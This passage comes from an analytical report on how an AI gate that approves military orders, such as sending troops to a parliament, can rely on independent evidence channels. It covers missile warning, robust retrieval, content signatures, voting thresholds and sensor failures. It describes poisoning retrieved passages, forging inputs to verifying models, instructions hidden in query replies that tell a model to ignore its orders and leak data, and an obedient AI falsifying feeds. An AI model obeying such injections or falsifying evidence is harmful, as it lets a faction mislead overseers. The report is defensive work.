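A lack of **separate storage and custody** can be harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues point out that two interfaces may draw on the same replica, cache or data-extraction job. If the city copies its recordings to the ministry's servers every hour and the gate reads the copies, the ministry's administrators can alter both channels. Zheng and colleagues argue that checks with a shared lineage should count as one failure domain (a group of parts that one fault can disable together), even if different models perform them.

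With **separate retrieval**, a different program searches each store, but both programs may use the same list of access rules. An official who reclassified the police log as restricted would then remove it from both sets of results without changing either program.

For two summaries to be independent, different people should write them separately, using different material. The summaries are no longer independent if the second analyst reads the first one's draft, or if both analysts use the same language model with the same instructions. An outside publication can also seem independent when it relies on the same source as the other evidence, as the news article that drew on Christopher Steele did in the Carter Page applications.

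Finally, the people who want the troops should not write **the question** that the models answer. The parliament's clerk could write standing questions in advance, such as whether a vote is due that day and whether the speaker has consented. This protection disappears if the software fills in a "current situation" field above each question by copying text from the order, because the faction then controls the description of events that the model uses to answer.

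A single shared step makes two channels dependent. If the cameras and microphones have different owners, servers and search software but one officer summarises both, that officer can falsify both.

### Why missile warning uses both heat and radar

American missile warning is the best-developed example of the first requirement. According to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), the US military guards against false alarms by requiring two different kinds of information source to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. Specialists call this dual phenomenology.

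Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of liftoff (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Ground radars then track the missile itself in the middle of its flight, from sites including Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Because the radars detect a solid object rather than heat, an error in the satellites' heat readings should not cause a matching error in the radar readings.

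Each type of sensor makes mistakes that the other can catch. After the false alarms of June 1980, two US senators investigated the system and published *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). They explain that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground could set them off. Officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980.

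The table shows which failures a comparison of the two sensor types covers.

| What happens | Satellites | Radars | Does comparing them help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural heat resembles a launch | Alarm | Nothing | Yes |
| A falling rocket body resembles a missile | Nothing | Alarm | Yes |
| A shared computer sends out false data | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, for anyone who can see the sensors' own output |
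| Another country fires a missile in training | Launch | Missile | No, because both sensors are right |
| A cruise missile or bomber approaches | Weak heat signal | Possible detection | Not reliably, because the satellites may miss it |
| Someone falsifies the data from both | False alarm | False alarm | No |

Separate sensors help only if their data also travels separately. In 1980 the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four command posts. The other radars, including those that would first detect Soviet land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. An officer at the Strategic Air Command could therefore check an alarm about land-based missiles directly against the satellites but had to rely on NORAD for radar confirmation.

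The June 1980 fault was in the device that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages. NORAD's own staff saw no missiles and could not see the messages they were sending to everyone else. Engineers later gave them a display of outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert bomber crews at any sign of an attack. After the fault, it told the officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct data first under most conditions.

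The warning sensors relied on different physics, but the Air Force had placed the management, maintenance and operation of all of them under the Strategic Air Command, which also controlled the bombers and land-based missiles that would respond to an attack. Hart and Goldwater found no sign that this had contributed to the false alarms. They recommended that one commander manage the whole warning system, because splitting the work among several commands made it hard to run well. But they wanted the judgement that an attack was under way to stay separate from the response. Unified management probably does reduce accidents, but it also makes every sensor depend on the same commander.

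Two systems can also share a channel by using the same equipment. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted instruction from 2011, which the military may since have replaced. One system warned national leaders of a strategic attack and another warned regional commanders of shorter-range missiles, but both used the same satellites and the same control station in Colorado. An officer who saw both systems report a launch could easily have overestimated the evidence. The regional system's top readiness rating also required two satellites to view an area from different angles. A second satellite helps locate a missile and may catch a fault in the first, but the two are not fully independent because both detect heat.

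Software can also end the separation between inputs by merging them after they arrive. Richter and Tom describe Chinese research on merging measurements from several sensors into one verdict. Merging reduces noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails, but it can make it hard to tell which sensors support the verdict. They infer that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule, but acknowledge that outsiders cannot know this with high confidence. A gate at the parliament would have the same problem if it gave the models a single threat score, because a score of 0.97 would not show whether the microphones had recorded any shots.

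### Reading each source alone

Even if the channels stay separate until they reach the model, one false source can change how the model interprets the others. A model that has read a forged message about gunmen may conclude from footage of members hurrying down a corridor that they are fleeing. Without the message, it would probably describe them as late for a meeting.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RobustRAG that prevents this. It has four steps:

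1. Software retrieves a set of passages and divides them into groups that have no passage in common. In the simplest version, each group is one passage.
2. A language model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. The software extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count.
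4. The model writes a final answer from the keywords with high enough counts, without seeing any of the passages.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, a simple vote can replace the last two steps. Suppose the honest passages give six votes to one answer and two to the runner-up. Three false passages can raise the runner-up to five at most, so the first answer still wins. This holds however persuasive the false passages are, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

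On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked, compared with 69% for a system that pooled the passages. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, as long as the number of false passages stayed within a fixed limit. They could prove this for none of the pooled system's answers. When they tested actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Most of the evaluation assumed few false passages, typically one in ten, and the language models tested are now old.

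A panel of different models that all read one pooled file lacks this protection, because the false source can affect how every model interprets the rest. Mohanty and colleagues used a three-model panel of this kind and concluded: "Isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence."

Isolation keeps the readings separate, but it does not make the sources independent. If one person writes six of the ten passages, that person gets six votes. Xiang and colleagues accept that their method can work only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Removing duplicates may not help. Mohanty and colleagues report that a duplicate filter caught none of the false documents in an earlier attack because a language model had written each one separately. A gate could instead group material by lineage and control, so that everything one office can falsify shares a single vote, no matter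 how many documents the office produces.

Reading sources separately would also help against misleading selections of true facts. A model that read the four true reports from the parliament one at a time should answer "I don't know" four times. But, as with the monitor that looks for direct support, the response would be slower to a real attack that only several reports together reveal. Xiang and colleagues face this trade-off when they choose the size of their groups. Larger groups give the model more information at once but leave fewer groups to outvote a false one. A reasonable compromise for the gate would be to let a model combine everything within one channel but nothing across channels.

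The rule for combining inputs also matters. In RobustRAG, the majority outweighs a few false sources. A stricter gate could require every channel to support the order, so that a single uncompromised channel could stop an unjustified one. But a broken channel could then also stop a justified order.

### What a digital signature can and cannot show

A model that receives a recording also needs some assurance that the recording came from the right camera. Digital signatures can provide it. The best-known system for pictures and video is content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). As the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes it, the record consists of signed statements about how someone made and edited a file. For a camera at the parliament, the process would run roughly as follows:

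1. The camera takes a picture and records statements, called assertions, about matters such as the device and any edits.
2. Its software computes a hash of the picture, which is a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel. The hash ties the assertions to that picture.
3. The software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret key that only this camera should hold.
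4. A time-stamping service can add its own signature to show that the record existed by a certain time.
5. Before the gate uses the picture, checking software recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures and looks up the signers on lists of trusted ones. C2PA (2025) describes separate trust lists for signers and for time-stamping services.

The fifth step would fail if an administrator later changed the footage in the database, or if the footage was changed during transmission. Text can be signed in the same way, so a police station could sign its log entries and the speaker's office could sign a statement of consent. Signing is a strong defence against tampering between the signer and the gate if nobody steals a key and the signing device works properly.

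The last condition can fail, as it did with a Nikon camera. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack combined a picture from a camera without content credentials with a black frame from one that had them. The second camera signed the result, which then passed an online check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture.

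Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reports that some verification sites kept accepting the falsified pictures. A gate would also have accepted them if its software did not check for revoked certificates.

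Engineers can fix a faulty camera, but three other limits would remain if every device worked perfectly.

A camera's signature cannot show that the scene was real, because the camera will sign a picture of actors with rifles, or of a screen playing old footage, just as it will sign a picture of a real attack. Likewise, the signature on a guard's message shows who sent it but not whether the guard was telling the truth.

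It also cannot show that nothing was left out. The faction could pass on the guard's report of a man with a rifle and withhold the later police message about his arrest, even if both had valid signatures. Numbering the records and including the hash of the previous record in each new one would expose a gap in the middle of a series. To notice that the latest records were missing, the gate would also need to get the newest number directly from the police. Neither check would reveal an event that nobody recorded.

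Signatures also cannot show that two signers are free of common control. The ministry might hold the keys for both the guard post and the police, or a minister might order both to sign. Both channels also depend on whoever maintains the trust list, who could add a false signer for either one. C2PA describes its assertions as signals that help a person judge whether to trust a file, which is a weaker claim than saying a valid signature proves the event happened.

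### Letting the models ask

The selection problem would be smaller if the models could choose some of their own evidence. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that in November 1979, officers could check the satellites and radars themselves instead of relying on a summary.

An approving model could have a similar right to query a street camera, the police log or the speaker's office, as long as the connections bypassed the platform that prepared the order and each source's owner signed the replies. Fresh requests also make forgery harder. If a model asks a camera to turn left and then show the east entrance, the faction cannot respond with last month's recording. It might still respond with video generated on demand, so this check gives less protection than it once would have.

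The gate should also record an unanswered query as a missing channel, never as agreement, because a faction may find it easier to cut a line than to forge a reply. The instruction that Hayes analyses told operators to announce "Nothing Heard" when somebody failed to answer a roll call. Routine messages are a good way to reveal a cut line. NORAD sent them to show the other command posts that their lines were working, but the messages looked like a real warning with zero missiles, so engineers changed the format after the faulty chip altered the zeros in June 1980.

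Queries create a new risk because someone may hide instructions to the model in a reply. Xiang and colleagues mention attacks in which retrieved text contains instructions for a model to ignore its orders and send private data elsewhere. Reading each reply separately limits how far such an attack can spread but does not prevent it.

The evidence should go to the gate as well as to the agent that proposed the action. Zheng and colleagues showed fresh evidence to AI agents that had made 192 unsafe proposals and gave each agent one chance to reconsider. When the evidence came from the same source as before, 92.2% of the proposals were still unsafe. When it came from an independent source, 69.8% were still unsafe, which is better but would be a very poor result for a system without a separate gate.

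### Sources outside the executive

The head of state may appear on the list for every camera, database and analyst in the executive branch. If the faction includes the head of state, adding more channels within that branch will not make the inputs independent. The gate would need sources that the head of state does not control.

| Source | What it could help to confirm | How it could fail or share the executive's control |
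|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images | Vehicles, crowds or damage outdoors | The state may license the company or be its largest customer |
| A court | Whether a decree is lawful, or whether a judge issued an order | The judges may know only what the government's file tells them |
| The legislature | Whether a vote is due, whether the speaker consents, and whether members asked for rescue | The faction may have allies among the members, or may be holding the speaker |
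| The press | Live pictures and accounts from several witnesses | Reporters may all be repeating one ministry statement |

These sources are more useful for some questions than others. A satellite cannot see gunmen in a hallway and may not pass overhead for hours. Courts are slow, and a judge in a courtroom cannot tell whether an attack has started. The legislature is probably the most useful source here, because the harm the faction intends depends on facts that the legislature knows first. An attack cannot change whether a vote was on the agenda, though it may prevent the speaker from answering.

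When an attack on a building is suspected, independent newsrooms are useful if their reporters can see the building for themselves. But ten articles that quote the interior minister should count as one original source. In the first few minutes, an absence of reports is weak evidence that there was no attack, because journalists may not have noticed it yet.

Outside sources have drawbacks in real emergencies. Asking a newspaper or a satellite company for information could reveal a planned operation, though watching a public broadcast would not. If every outside source had to agree, a foreign government that hacked one of them could stop the state from defending its parliament. The state could limit both problems by asking each source for a narrow fact, such as whether the speaker consented, instead of asking it to judge the whole operation.

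These sources also have to reach the models by their own routes rather than through a platform such as Maven, whose operators could filter them.

### Counting roots and planting lies

A state can check much of this before it relies on the gate. The first step is to record where each piece of evidence came from. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving every piece an identifier and recording its upstream sources, the time of the observation and whether the source is working properly.

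Bara represents lineage as a graph, in which arrows lead from each observation or document to whatever people or software made from it. Suppose the models receive a guard's radio call, a translation of it, a threat score calculated from it, a camera clip, and a summary of the call and the clip. These five items trace back to two roots, the call and the clip. An auditor can then label each root and each later step with everyone who controls it. If the guard commander controls both the radio and the camera, the two roots provide only one independent channel.

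Missile warning has long required a simple check for duplicate reports. The system that Hayes describes sent each report by a fast route and again by a slower route that was more likely to survive an attack. Software tracked the messages and deleted the second copy so that one launch would not look like two. Detecting duplicates is straightforward when engineers design both routes, but harder when analysts paraphrase one another.

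Secret sources complicate the audit, because an intelligence agency may refuse to name them. Bara suggests that cryptography might let an agency prove that two reports share no root without revealing the roots, but leaves the design to future work. The lineage record can also be false. If the platform writes every record itself, its administrators can invent a second source. Auditors should therefore visit some of the sensors and offices in person and check that the recorded paths exist.

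The next task is to find out what happens when somebody lies. Testers could take the following steps on a copy of the system:

1. Run a set of orders with honest data and record how often the gate approves unjustified orders and rejects justified ones.
2. Plant a false entry in one channel, leave the other honest, and measure false approvals again.
3. Repeat this with the false entry in the other channel.
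4. Plant matching false entries in both channels and compare the results.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern with accidental faults, and false approvals rose sharply once every source was unreliable. If false approvals are rare with one false channel and common with two, the genuine channel is preventing them. If one false channel causes nearly as many as two, either the channels join somewhere or the models are ignoring the genuine one. The lineage record should help to show which. Few false approvals even with two false channels would suggest that the forgeries are poor or that the models reject nearly everything, and the rejection rate for justified orders would help to distinguish the two.

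A model should not be able to infer the right answer from the mere presence of a hidden, planted change. In Zheng and colleagues' scenarios, the planted change was dangerous about half the time and harmless otherwise, so a model could not do well just by rejecting anything that looked unusual.

Testers also need to try hard to win. Mohanty and colleagues' defence cut the success of a standard attack from 79% to 1%, but it gave no protection once the attackers changed the format of their documents to get past the first filter. A drill that used only the standard attack would have made the defence look excellent. To test control directly, the state could give testers the passwords and authority of one office and see how many channels they can falsify within a day.

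The number of drills limits what the state can conclude about the gate's false-approval rate. If the gate makes no false approvals in 60 independent trials, the true rate could still be nearly 5% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no false approvals. These figures apply only to forgeries like the ones in the drills, and a faction may think of a better one.

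Drills can cause false alarms, as NORAD's test data did in 1979. NORAD then built a test site that Hart and Goldwater describe as electrically and physically separate from the operational computers. The parliament's drills should likewise run on equipment that cannot send orders to armed units. But a separate copy may differ from the live system, so auditors would have to compare the two and repeat the drills whenever either changes. For example, if a contractor merges two databases, the next test with a false entry in one channel should produce about as many false approvals as the earlier test with false entries in both.

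## How many independent inputs are enough, and what do they cost?

The number of channels a state needs depends on *f*, the number a faction can falsify at the same time. When the readings are numbers, such as a count of people in a room, the state can collect 2*f* + 1 of them and take the median. If at most *f* readings are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest readings.

Suppose five devices count the people in the parliament's entrance hall. The three honest counts are 12, 14 and 15, and a faction makes the other two devices report 200. The median is then 15, or 12 if the faction reports zero instead. To push the median above every honest count, the faction would need to falsify three devices, because the median is the third-highest of the five readings. The average gives no such protection, since two reports of 200 raise it to about 88.

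*DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves this result for networks that supply outside facts, such as the price of Bitcoin, to programs on a blockchain. It sets separate limits for false data sources and for dishonest nodes, the computers that read the sources. The approving models at the parliament correspond to the nodes, so adding models cannot make up for a shortage of honest sources. Protocols for reaching agreement among computers ensure that they settle on the same value, but that value can still be false. *DORA* also counts a source as false if it fails to reply within a time limit. Where honest sources may be slow, it recommends contacting 3*f* + 1 sources and waiting for 2*f* + 1 replies, which means contacting four sources instead of three when *f* is 1.

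Whether gunmen are in the parliament is a yes-or-no question. If *f* + 1 channels report an attack, at least one of them is honest, so the faction cannot produce a false alarm by itself. With 2*f* + 1 channels in total, there are also enough honest ones to confirm a real attack without the faction's help. If one channel is false, a state therefore needs three in total to protect against both false alarms and missed attacks, and reports of an attack from any two are enough to support the order.

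### The limit at one half

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied a similar problem in systems such as power grids and chemical plants. They proved that no method can reliably reconstruct a system's true state once an attacker controls half or more of its sensors. For example, if two of four sensors fit one account and the other two fit another, either pair could be the false one. For almost all systems of the kind they studied, correction is possible up to that limit, so three or four sensors are enough to correct for one false sensor, and five are enough to correct for two.

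The proof assumes that the system follows known linear equations and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The defender does not know which sensors these are, and their false readings can take any value. Fawzi and colleagues justify the fixed set of sensors by arguing that taking over a new one is slow compared with the calculation. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) makes the same assumption and also caps the number of attacked sensors.

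The argument about two evenly matched accounts does not depend on equations, so it also applies to events at a parliament, which no equations describe. If two channels show gunmen and two show a quiet hallway, a model would need outside knowledge to choose between them. The assumed maximum number of attacked sensors is harder to apply, because at the parliament it amounts to a guess about who might join a plot.

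Only sensors that respond to the fact in question count towards the limit. If three feeds cover the east entrance, the state can withstand one false feed there, however many other feeds its platform collects. Detecting a forgery takes fewer channels than correcting it. If one of two channels is false, the models can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which channel is false.

### Comparing the rules

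Real channels also make errors even when no one has tampered with them. As an illustration, suppose that, for any given order, there is a 1% chance that a faction has captured a channel and made it show an attack that isn't happening. Each channel shows a real attack 95% of the time, the channels fail independently, and the models read them correctly. The last column adds a 0.2% chance that one office controls every channel and falsifies them all.

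| Channels that must show an attack | False alarms | Real attacks detected | Channels a saboteur must blind to block the order | False alarms with possible common control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 95% | 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 90.3% | 1 | 0.21% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 85.7% | 1 | 0.20% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 99.3% | 2 | 0.23% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 3 | 0.20% |

The false-alarm rate for two of three is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, where the first term covers the three ways to capture exactly two channels and the second covers capturing all three. If the channels are independent, this rule produces far fewer false alarms than relying on one channel and also misses fewer attacks. Requiring two of two produces even fewer false alarms but misses almost one real attack in ten.

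The table assumes that a faction starts afresh with every order, but a patient faction can capture one channel and wait for a chance to capture another. Once it holds one, its chance of success is 1% under the two-of-two rule and about 2% under the two-of-three rule, because capturing either of the remaining channels is enough.

### When one office controls every channel

A 0.2% chance of common control raises the false-alarm rate for two of two from 0.01% to 0.21%, and for two of three from 0.03% to 0.23%. Nearly all the false alarms then come from that one office. Going from three channels to five lowers the rate only to 0.20%. Keeping three channels and reducing the chance of common control to 0.02% would lower the rate to 0.05%.

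Common control also limits confidence in an alarm. If one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, 95% confidence requires a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, as with the single feed. Five independent channels under the three-of-five rule would give about 100,000. But a 0.2% chance of common control limits the ratio to 500 at most, however many channels the state adds, so the chance that the alarm is genuine is at most about a third.

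Nobody has measured how often one office could falsify every channel behind a military decision, but engineers have studied how often a single cause accidentally disables several safety components. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They recommended assuming that 11–20% of failures, depending on the equipment, have a cause that also disables similar components. For gas and fire detectors they recommended 15%, up from 7% in the industry's earlier handbook. They concluded that earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic.

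In the parliament example, each channel is false about 1.2% of the time, and common control accounts for about a sixth of that. This assumed share is close to what Hauge and colleagues found for equipment that fails by accident. But the shares they found varied greatly between installations, and a faction would deliberately look for the shared weakness.

### Two frozen sensors outvote a third

A two-of-three comparison failed on a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich in November 2014. The Airbus A321 had three sensors measuring the angle at which air met the aircraft. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, includes the manufacturer's finding that two of them froze at nearly the same angle during the climb. As the aircraft sped up, its computers treated that angle as dangerously high and pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending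 at about 4,000 feet per minute.

The computers then rejected the third sensor because it differed too much from the other two. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the third sensor was the one working correctly. The pilots levelled off but had to keep pulling back on the control stick. Technicians on the ground, who had received readings from all three sensors, suggested that the two in agreement might be frozen. The crew switched off one of the units relaying those readings, which disabled the automatic protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

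In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board, after ice blocked its angle sensors without the crew's knowledge, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. All three sensors came from one manufacturer, had the same part number and were exposed to the same cold air. More sensors of that type might have frozen too.

A gate that reported only the majority's verdict would hide the kind of evidence that helped the technicians. A safer gate would record every channel's reading and show any dissenting one to people outside the office that requested the troops. The dissenting channel could be broken, or it could be the only one the faction has not compromised.

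### Missed emergencies and sabotage

Requiring more channels to agree makes forgery harder but sabotage easier. If *k* of *n* channels must show an attack, a faction must forge *k* channels to cause a false alarm, and a saboteur must blind *n* − *k* + 1 to block a justified order. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so adding one channel can increase either number by one, but not both.

If both of two channels must report an attack before soldiers are sent, a saboteur who cuts one cable can keep them away from a real attack. Under a two-of-three rule, the order can still go ahead after one cable is cut, but both remaining channels must detect the attack, which lowers detection from 99.3% to 90.3%. Disabling a channel may also be easier than forging its reports.

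Real attackers might cut the power or start a fire, which could make several channels fail at once. The table assumes that channels miss attacks independently, so it is probably too optimistic about detection as well as forgery. Separate power supplies would help with a power cut only if the same attack could not disable them all.

### Delay, secrecy and money

Reading a second source need not take much computing time. In Zheng and colleagues' trial on a working database, two models took a median of 6.1 seconds to decide when they read a shared copy, and 6.4 seconds when one of them read an independent source. More than half of that time was spent loading models onto one small computer.

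Most of the delay at a parliament would come from waiting for the sources. A clerk might take five minutes to answer a call, and a satellite might not pass overhead for hours. The state needs a deadline after which the gate treats a source as missing. A short deadline excludes slow but honest sources, while a long one gives real attackers more time. A saboteur could exploit either choice by slowing a channel down instead of cutting it off.

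Secrecy can keep useful sources from the models. An intelligence agency may refuse to let a commercial developer's model read its intercepts, or provide only a summary. The models would then depend on that summary, as American analysts depended on German reports about Curveball. Moving every source onto one classified network would let the models read them all, but could put them under the same administrators. A closed network might also cut the models off from newspapers, the city's microphones and the speaker's office.

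Separate channels also cost money because they need their own sensors, storage and staff. Armed forces that have merged several data systems into one platform would lose some of the savings if they had to keep parts of those systems separate. Separate channels may be affordable for a few orders, such as sending troops to a parliament, but much less so for every military decision. The state could therefore reserve the strictest rules for orders that could help someone seize power.

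### A measured trade-off

Zheng and colleagues measured how much useful work is lost when a gate is made safer. Besides reading records, their gate could pass a case to a person or use an exact guard, which is software that checks some of an action's conditions directly in the system the action will change. The selective gate in the table uses information such as the age of the records to select the checks for each case.

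| Gate | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely without a person | Cases passed to a person | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Two models, shared source | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% | 2.0 |
| One model, independent source | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Selective gate | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| Exact guard, then independent source | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% | 8.8 |

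The rows with checks do not add up to 100% because the gate also blocked some proposals outright. The costs are averages based on assumed prices: 1 for reading the shared source, 3 for the independent one, 2 for the exact guard and 10 for a person's decision.

One model with an independent source was both safer and more useful than two models with a shared one. Getting below 1% unsafe actions took much more human work, since the gate passed more than half of its cases to people and completed fewer than a third of the tasks by itself. The 0.8% and 1.9% figures also depend on the assumption that people never make an unsafe decision. If the gate at the parliament passes difficult orders to a general who belongs to the faction, those orders may be the most dangerous cases.

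The selective gate performed worse on types of fault missing from its training data. For two such types, unsafe actions reached 16% and 26%, compared with a target of 5%. A faction could choose its deception to exploit this weakness.

In the database trial, the best gate used no verifying model. It was an exact guard that rechecked every condition at the moment of the change, and it allowed no unsafe actions in 216 runs and completed 81% of tasks safely. A gate that used two models, one with an independent source, was less safe and completed only 41%. As the parliament's gate released the troops, it could likewise recheck the day's agenda and the speaker's signed consent on the parliament's own systems, but it could not use a database to establish whether there are gunmen in the hall.

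### What if the state owns every sensor?

All these calculations assume that someone outside the faction controls at least some of the channels. But by law, the defence ministry may own every camera and radar the gate uses, and the head of state may command the ministry. The chance of common control is then the chance that the faction controls this chain of command. In an executive coup, that chance is close to 1, so neither two-of-three nor three-of-five provides much protection.

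A minister who owns the sensors still needs someone to falsify their readings. With three feeds run by different technicians, more people can refuse or warn a journalist than with one. This human check is useful, but automation may remove it. If a single administrator or an obedient AI system can alter every feed, adding sensors no longer means the minister needs more people.

Outside sources are the most direct response to shared inputs, but a government can influence them without owning them. Ballinger and Toombs (2026) argue in the New York Times opinion video *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* that American pressure led commercial satellite companies to restrict images of the Middle East. Ballinger, a researcher who uses such images to monitor conflicts, says the companies comply because the US government is their biggest customer.

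In July the satellite company Planet Labs restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). Some were almost four months old by then. At the end of November, companies were withholding images of the Middle East war at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). US officials and members of Congress feared that Iran would use the images to target American bases, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

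That reason may be sincere, and none of these reports suggests that anyone falsified an image. But the restrictions show that a government can cut off an outside source during a crisis, when the government has a plausible security reason and the gate most depends on it. Images that arrive months later may help an inquiry but would be too late to help stop troops. The parliament could contract with companies in several countries, although each would face pressure from its own government.

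**Dividing ownership by law** would make the separation more durable. The legislature could own the cameras inside its building and employ their operators, while a city or court controlled another channel. The law could forbid ministers to give the operators orders, even in an emergency, and require the legislature's consent to any change. This would directly reduce the chance that one party controls more than one channel, which helps more than adding sensors.

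Legal ownership still depends on people obeying the law. A head of state might appoint loyal officials to each body, cut a body's budget or ignore a court's ruling. If the faction also controls a majority in the legislature, it may be able to change the law. Divided ownership does not protect the channels from ordinary accidents, and separate offices may maintain them less well than one specialised agency would.

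Under the rule of **no action when channels disagree**, the faction cannot move the troops if it controls only some of the channels. The rule does not protect against one owner who sends the same report through every channel, and it works badly when the faction benefits from keeping the troops where they are.

### When doing nothing helps the faction

Engineers can often choose a safe default because stopping a machine is usually less dangerous than letting it run. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that designers of industrial safety systems commonly make them shut a process down when a component fails or power is lost. This design also causes unnecessary shutdowns. A gate that controls troops is different because keeping them in place is not always safer.

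Suppose the head of state's armed supporters storm the parliament to stop the vote. The ministry's cameras show an empty hallway, but the city's microphones record gunfire. If the gate rejects the order to send troops whenever its inputs disagree, the troops stay in their barracks and the faction succeeds by hiding a real attack.

Inaction can also preserve an earlier mistake. The faction may already have used a forged report to get a cordon approved. When the speaker later asks the troops to leave, the ministry's channel may still show danger. If withdrawing the troops requires the same agreement as deploying them, one false channel can keep them at the doors.

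The state could reduce this problem by choosing a different default for each type of order. An approval to surround the parliament could expire after an hour unless fresh evidence supported it, and the speaker could have the power to order a withdrawal without the gate's consent. Real attackers might then wait for the approval to expire, and a faction holding the speaker could force a withdrawal. But the soldiers would no longer stay just because nobody could settle a disagreement.

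When the channels give conflicting reports about a new attack, the gate could authorise a smaller response while it seeks another source. For example, guards under the speaker's command could enter the building and report what they find, while the army stays outside the cordon that the faction wants. The guards may be too few to stop a serious attack, and the faction may have recruited some of them. They would be useful mainly because the next report would come from people who have been inside the building.
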